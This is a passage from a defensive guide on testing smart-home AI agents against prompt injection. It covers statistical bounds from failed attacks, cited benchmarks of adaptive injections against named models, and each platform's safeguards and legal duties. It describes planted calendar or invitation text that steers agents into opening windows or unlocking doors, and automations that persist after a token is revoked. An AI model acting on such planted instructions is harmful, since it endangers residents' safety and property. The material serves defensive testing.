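| Wrongly blocked commands | Legitimate calls the gate blocked, divided by all legitimate calls | It leaves out requests that an agent never turned into a call |
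| Time to contain | Seconds from the alert until the gate refuses calls from every affected agent | It leaves out damage before the alert |

The household should count device changes by looking at the lamps, because the test also checks whether the agent reports its actions accurately. It should also count any calls the agent proposed but the gate blocked. Those attacks failed, but they show that the planted text steered the agent, and a gap in the rules would have let them through.

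A tester can measure the time to contain by planting a false "away" entry and starting a stopwatch when a monitor or a resident notices it. The alert should come after the agents have read the entry, which is the harder and more realistic case. In a home without special software, a person spends most of the measured time finding the right switch, so it's worth testing with whoever knows the system least.

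### What 50 failed attacks prove

Suppose 50 planted instructions all fail. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 attempts, p is 5.8%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer, 6%.

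| Attempts, all failed | True success rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At 5.8% per attempt, someone who sent one invitation a month would have about an even chance of succeeding within a year. If the 50 attempts are split evenly among six input sources, each source gets about eight, so the success rate through any one of them could be as high as 31%.

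The attempts also have to be independent. If a tester sends ten different instructions five times each, and each wording either always works or never does, the repeats add no information and the bound is the one for ten attempts rather than 50.

This arithmetic applies to the model, whose behaviour varies from run to run. The gate follows fixed rules, so if it blocks a call to unlock the door, it will block the identical call tomorrow unless someone has changed the rules or the software. Testing each rule once, plus once on either side of each numerical limit, is therefore more useful than sending the same forbidden call 50 times. A household can check the gate's protections in an afternoon, but it could never run enough trials to establish that a model fails less than once in a thousand attempts. This is a practical reason to put the important protections in the gate.

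Small samples can still settle some comparisons. If one set-up stops all 50 attacks and completes 6 of 20 ordinary tasks, while another lets one attack through and completes 19 tasks, there is little doubt that the second is more useful. The test hardly separates them on security, because the upper bounds on attack success are 5.8% for the first and 9.1% for the second.

### Attackers who revise their attempts

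These bounds don't apply to an attacker who learns from each failure. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of instructions planted in web pages, the original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the agent. When the researchers revised each injection in response to what the agent did, with up to 64 attempts per task, the success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% against the other five.

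Some of that rise comes from having 64 attempts instead of one. The results also depend on the attacker's goal. Attacks that only had to corrupt the agent's answer succeeded in 41% of tasks against Sonnet 5 and 81% against GPT-5.5, while those that had to change something in an application succeeded in 8% and 29%. An attack that opens a window has to make such a change, but one that gives a false answer about when the carer is coming does not, and no gate checks that answer.

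Small models, which a household might run on its own hardware, have the same problem even with a defence in place. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured the success rate of the most effective attack against each of several defences on a model with four billion parameters. These rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for attacks that adapted.

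Checks outside the model have worked better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that inspected each reply before delivery prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. But blocking a known secret is easier than deciding whether a resident wants fresh air, so the result transfers best to rules like the ban on unlocking the door.

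Another paper, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), tested Progent, whose rules run outside the model. Standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and adaptive ones 2.6%. Adaptive attacks shouldn't do worse than standard ones, and the researchers acknowledge that their adaptive attacks may have been weak.

A household can approximate an adaptive attacker by having someone else in the family spend an evening rewriting the invitations that failed. If none of the rewrites work, the household should record that one person tried for three hours and failed, rather than convert the result into a percentage.

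### What general benchmarks leave out

A buyer is more likely to see a benchmark score than to run any of these tests. AgentDojo, the benchmark behind many of the results on rules and source labels, measures whether the attacker achieves their goal and whether the agent completes the user's task. Its office, banking, travel and messaging tasks don't involve doors, heating, microphones or people asleep in the home.

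Chang and colleagues classified the attacks in nine benchmarks by nine properties, such as whether the text is visible and whether it waits for a condition. Most of the attacks are visible, written in plain language, complete in one message and effective immediately. The calendar attack on Gemini waited for the user to say "thanks", so it doesn't fit this pattern. Of the 144 possible pairings of properties, 19 appear in none of the nine benchmarks. One benchmark contains 208,095 attacks on an email assistant but organises them around only four scenarios, so its size adds little variety.

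The 40 attacks that Chang and colleagues used against CaMeL show that these gaps matter. They began as AgentDojo cases in which every attack failed against the same model with no defence. After the researchers rewrote them to be conditional, stay on topic and alter content instead of adding an action, seven succeeded against the undefended model. The original result wasn't wrong, but it covered only one kind of attack, and even for that kind 40 failures are compatible with a true success rate of 7%. Eight of the rewritten attacks succeeded against MELON, a defence that compares the agent's behaviour with and without the user's task. MELON therefore didn't help here, though one extra success is no evidence that it made things worse.

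InjecAgent is older. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that in 2024 a GPT-4 agent followed about 24% of InjecAgent's planted instructions, or 47% with a more forceful prompt, but those figures are now out of date. The same review mentions ToolEmu, which does include smart locks and home assistants among its high-stakes tools. *ClawSafety* (2026) is closer to how a self-hosted assistant is used, because it tests personal agents that have extensive rights on their owner's computer and plants instructions in web pages, email and add-on skills.

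HomeBench contains 175,000 test instructions for household devices. Some are deliberately invalid, so the benchmark can show whether an agent acts when it should report a problem. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez used 250 of its hardest cases, none of which includes an attacker, and the best model scored 89.9%. A household that wants to score an agent on both usefulness and security in a home like its own still has to run its own test.

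### Home Assistant's two routes

Home Assistant is the clearest example of the choice a product makes for its owner, because it offers both the narrow Assist interface and the general web interface. An agent that uses the general interface presents a token and can do everything the token's owner may do, except for actions its tools don't provide.

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez preferred the general interface because it gives agents more autonomy. They wanted agents that could repair a broken automation, which Assist doesn't allow. But they took precautions that a household might skip. They used a temporary token that an authorised user could revoke from the dashboard, and they gave the agent no tools for the operating system or the network settings. When they asked it for information from those areas, it tried to get it with the tools it had and failed.

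Their agent could also write working automations, which would defeat the example household's rule against schedules. An automation stays in the hub after someone revokes the token, so an agent with ten minutes of access could set the window to open every night. Home Assistant's ordinary long-lived tokens are a further risk because they last ten years.

| Question | Assist | General interface with a token |
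|---|---|---|
| Which devices can the agent operate? | Those the owner exposes | All those the token's owner can operate |
| Can it write automations? | No | Yes |
| Can it repair a failed connection? | No | Often |
| What must the household test? | That unexposed devices stay out of reach | Every tool, every device and every automation |

The household can keep the general token in the gate and give the agents only the narrow functions that the gate offers. For repairs, a resident can give an agent a token that expires the same evening and then look through the list of automations. A household without a gate should use Assist without exposing the lock, the camera or the window to it.

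### Google Home with Gemini

Google offers three ways to give its AI access to a home, each with different limits. The first is the Gemini app on a phone, which Google says in its help pages can't unlock a door or complete security actions that need a PIN. Google also describes the home controls as "for convenience only". The app can use every device that the account can, including any added later. A household that adds a powered window to its account gives Gemini access to it without making a separate decision, so the list of devices needs checking after each purchase.

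Gemini for Home, the assistant on speakers and displays, is the second route. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* says that once someone switches it on, everyone in the home can use it and the home can't go back to the older Google Assistant. With the top subscription, people can search the camera's history by voice. The household's managers decide whether this works only for voices the system recognises or also for guests and children. Limiting it to recognised voices is safer, because a burglar could use the answer to a question like "what happened in my home today?"

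Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* reports that the assistant can now also trigger a household routine based on what a camera sees. The test with the printed card in front of the camera is therefore worth running on a shop-bought system.

Home MCP, the third route, lets outside agents operate the home. Google opened early access to top-tier subscribers in the United States, with rate limits and a ban on sensitive actions such as unlocking doors. Google's server enforces the ban, so it should hold even if the outside agent is compromised. Connecting a self-hosted agent to Google devices this way is much safer than giving it an account password.

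A rule for device makers underlies all three. Google's *Secondary User Verification* requires a PIN for unlocking, disarming an alarm, switching a camera on or off, and opening or closing a door, garage, gate or window. Together with the limits on the phone app, this should prevent a repeat of the 2025 window attack there, provided the maker registered the device as a window. The list doesn't include curtains, blinds, shutters or boilers. A motorised shutter may be all that covers an open window. The only temperature control on the list is for air conditioners in Japan, which need a yes or no. A PIN also gives no protection if it is in a note or email that the assistant can read.

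By default, Google keeps a history of activity such as voice queries for 18 months, and it uses this history to train its models while the setting is on. Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity* explains how to shorten this period or turn the history off. It does not mention a record linking an action to the outside text the assistant had read beforehand, which a resident would need after a planted invitation.

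Gemini for Home is still changing. Google (2026) labelled it "Early Access" in its release notes in June. The company warns that Gemini helps write those notes and that they may need correction, so a household shouldn't rely on them to learn when to test again.

### Alexa+ and the other platforms

Amazon's Alexa can do more with locks. According to an older Consumer Reports article, when Alexa gained the ability to unlock doors, the feature was off by default, required a spoken PIN each time and turned off after three wrong attempts. But the lock maker Schlage (2023) told customers they could include both locking and unlocking in an Alexa routine. If a routine can unlock the door without the PIN, any agent that can start the routine can unlock the door too. Both accounts predate Alexa+, the version built on language models, so an owner should test this with a lamp in place of the lock. Google's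 phone app can also start routines, but it skips actions it doesn't support.

Amazon's *Use Night or Vacation Mode with Alexa+* describes modes that lock the doors and arm the alarm. Both actions are mostly safe for an agent to take by mistake. Blink, Amazon's camera brand, also treats arming as the safer action. Its *Alexa Access Code* explains that a spoken command needs a four-digit code to disarm the system but not to arm it.

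An upgrade can also remove a protection. Owners of Amazon's earbuds and smart glasses can block answers about their contacts, shopping and smart-home devices while their phone is locked. According to Amazon's *Set Up Lock Screen Security with Alexa*, that setting isn't available with Alexa+.

Apple has long required people to unlock their phone before Siri opens a door. Its Home app keeps up to 30 days of activity for locks, garage doors and alarms, and its home hub can analyse camera video locally. Samsung's SmartThings gives outside programs tokens with separate permissions for reading devices and operating them. Since the end of 2024, tokens that users create by hand have expired after 24 hours, which limits the damage from a stolen one. However, a permission to operate all devices covers the lock as well as the lamps. Both companies designed these controls before language models were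 choosing the commands.

A self-hosted agent such as OpenClaw has no device rules of its own. It can do whatever its computer account and logins allow, and running its tools in a container is optional. It has the broadest access of any arrangement here when it connects to Home Assistant with a general token. If it connects through Assist or Google's Home MCP instead, it can't exceed the limits set on that side of the connection.

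| Platform | Devices within an agent's reach | Unlocking a door | What the owner can look up afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Home with Gemini | All in the account, including later additions | Not through the phone app or Home MCP | Voice queries, for 18 months by default |
| Alexa+ | Those linked to the account | With a PIN; routines need testing | Voice history |
| Apple Home | Those in the home | After unlocking the phone | Lock and alarm activity, for 30 days |
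| SmartThings | Those the token covers | If the token covers the lock | Device history |
| Home Assistant, Assist | Those the owner exposes | If the owner exposes the lock | Device changes, for 10 days by default |
| Home Assistant, general token | All those the token's owner can operate | Yes | The same |
| OpenClaw | Whatever its logins reach | If a login allows it | Its own logs |

Companies such as Anthropic now publish attack success rates for their models. None of the home-platform documentation cited here gives such a rate for the finished product, with its microphones, calendar and devices connected, or explains how the product keeps its specialist agents apart. A buyer can ask the maker for both and treat a refusal as a reason to leave the door lock disconnected.

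### What the law requires of makers

Since 29 April 2024, the United Kingdom has barred makers of connected consumer products from shipping them with a shared default password. Makers must also publish a contact for reporting security flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. The rules cover cameras and smart speakers but exclude most laptops and desktop computers, so they do not cover an agent that someone installs on a home PC. They also do not address what an assistant may do with a command it has read in an email.

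These three duties come from ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard for connected consumer devices whose current version dates from 2024. It is voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it. Under its other provisions, makers should keep devices working through network and power failures, which the household's cut-network test checks, and validate incoming data. This validation catches malformed input, but it would miss a planted calendar title because the title is well-formed. ETSI has since published a separate standard for AI systems, EN 304 223, which deals with indirect prompt injection.

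The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label from the Federal Communications Commission for wireless household devices. Its lead administrator, UL Solutions, withdrew in December 2025, before any product had carried the label. A buyer therefore can't infer anything about a device from the absence of the mark. The label's criteria cover access control, updates and data protection, but they don't include a test for whether an agent follows instructions in text written by a stranger.

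The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes furthest. It has been in force since December 2024, but most of its duties don't apply until 11 December 2027. Makers have already had to report attacks since 11 September 2026, with an early warning to the authorities due within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The Act lists smart-home assistants, door locks, security cameras and alarm systems as "important" products, which will need an outside assessment unless the maker follows approved standards. It also covers cloud services that a product depends on, so a maker can't avoid the Act by running the model elsewhere. Free software that nobody supplies commercially is largely exempt, and that includes many self-hosted agents.

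From 2027 the Act will require makers to protect commands against manipulation that the user hasn't authorised, and to record relevant internal activity. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but a calendar title that makes an agent open a window fits that description of manipulation well, and a log of tool calls would be a natural way to meet the recording requirement. It is unsettled whether regulators will read the Act this way.

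Separately from security duties, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes producers liable for injury and property damage caused by defects. It treats software as a product, and member states must apply it to products sold from 9 December 2026. A household claiming for a burst pipe will have to show what its agents did, so it needs its own log.
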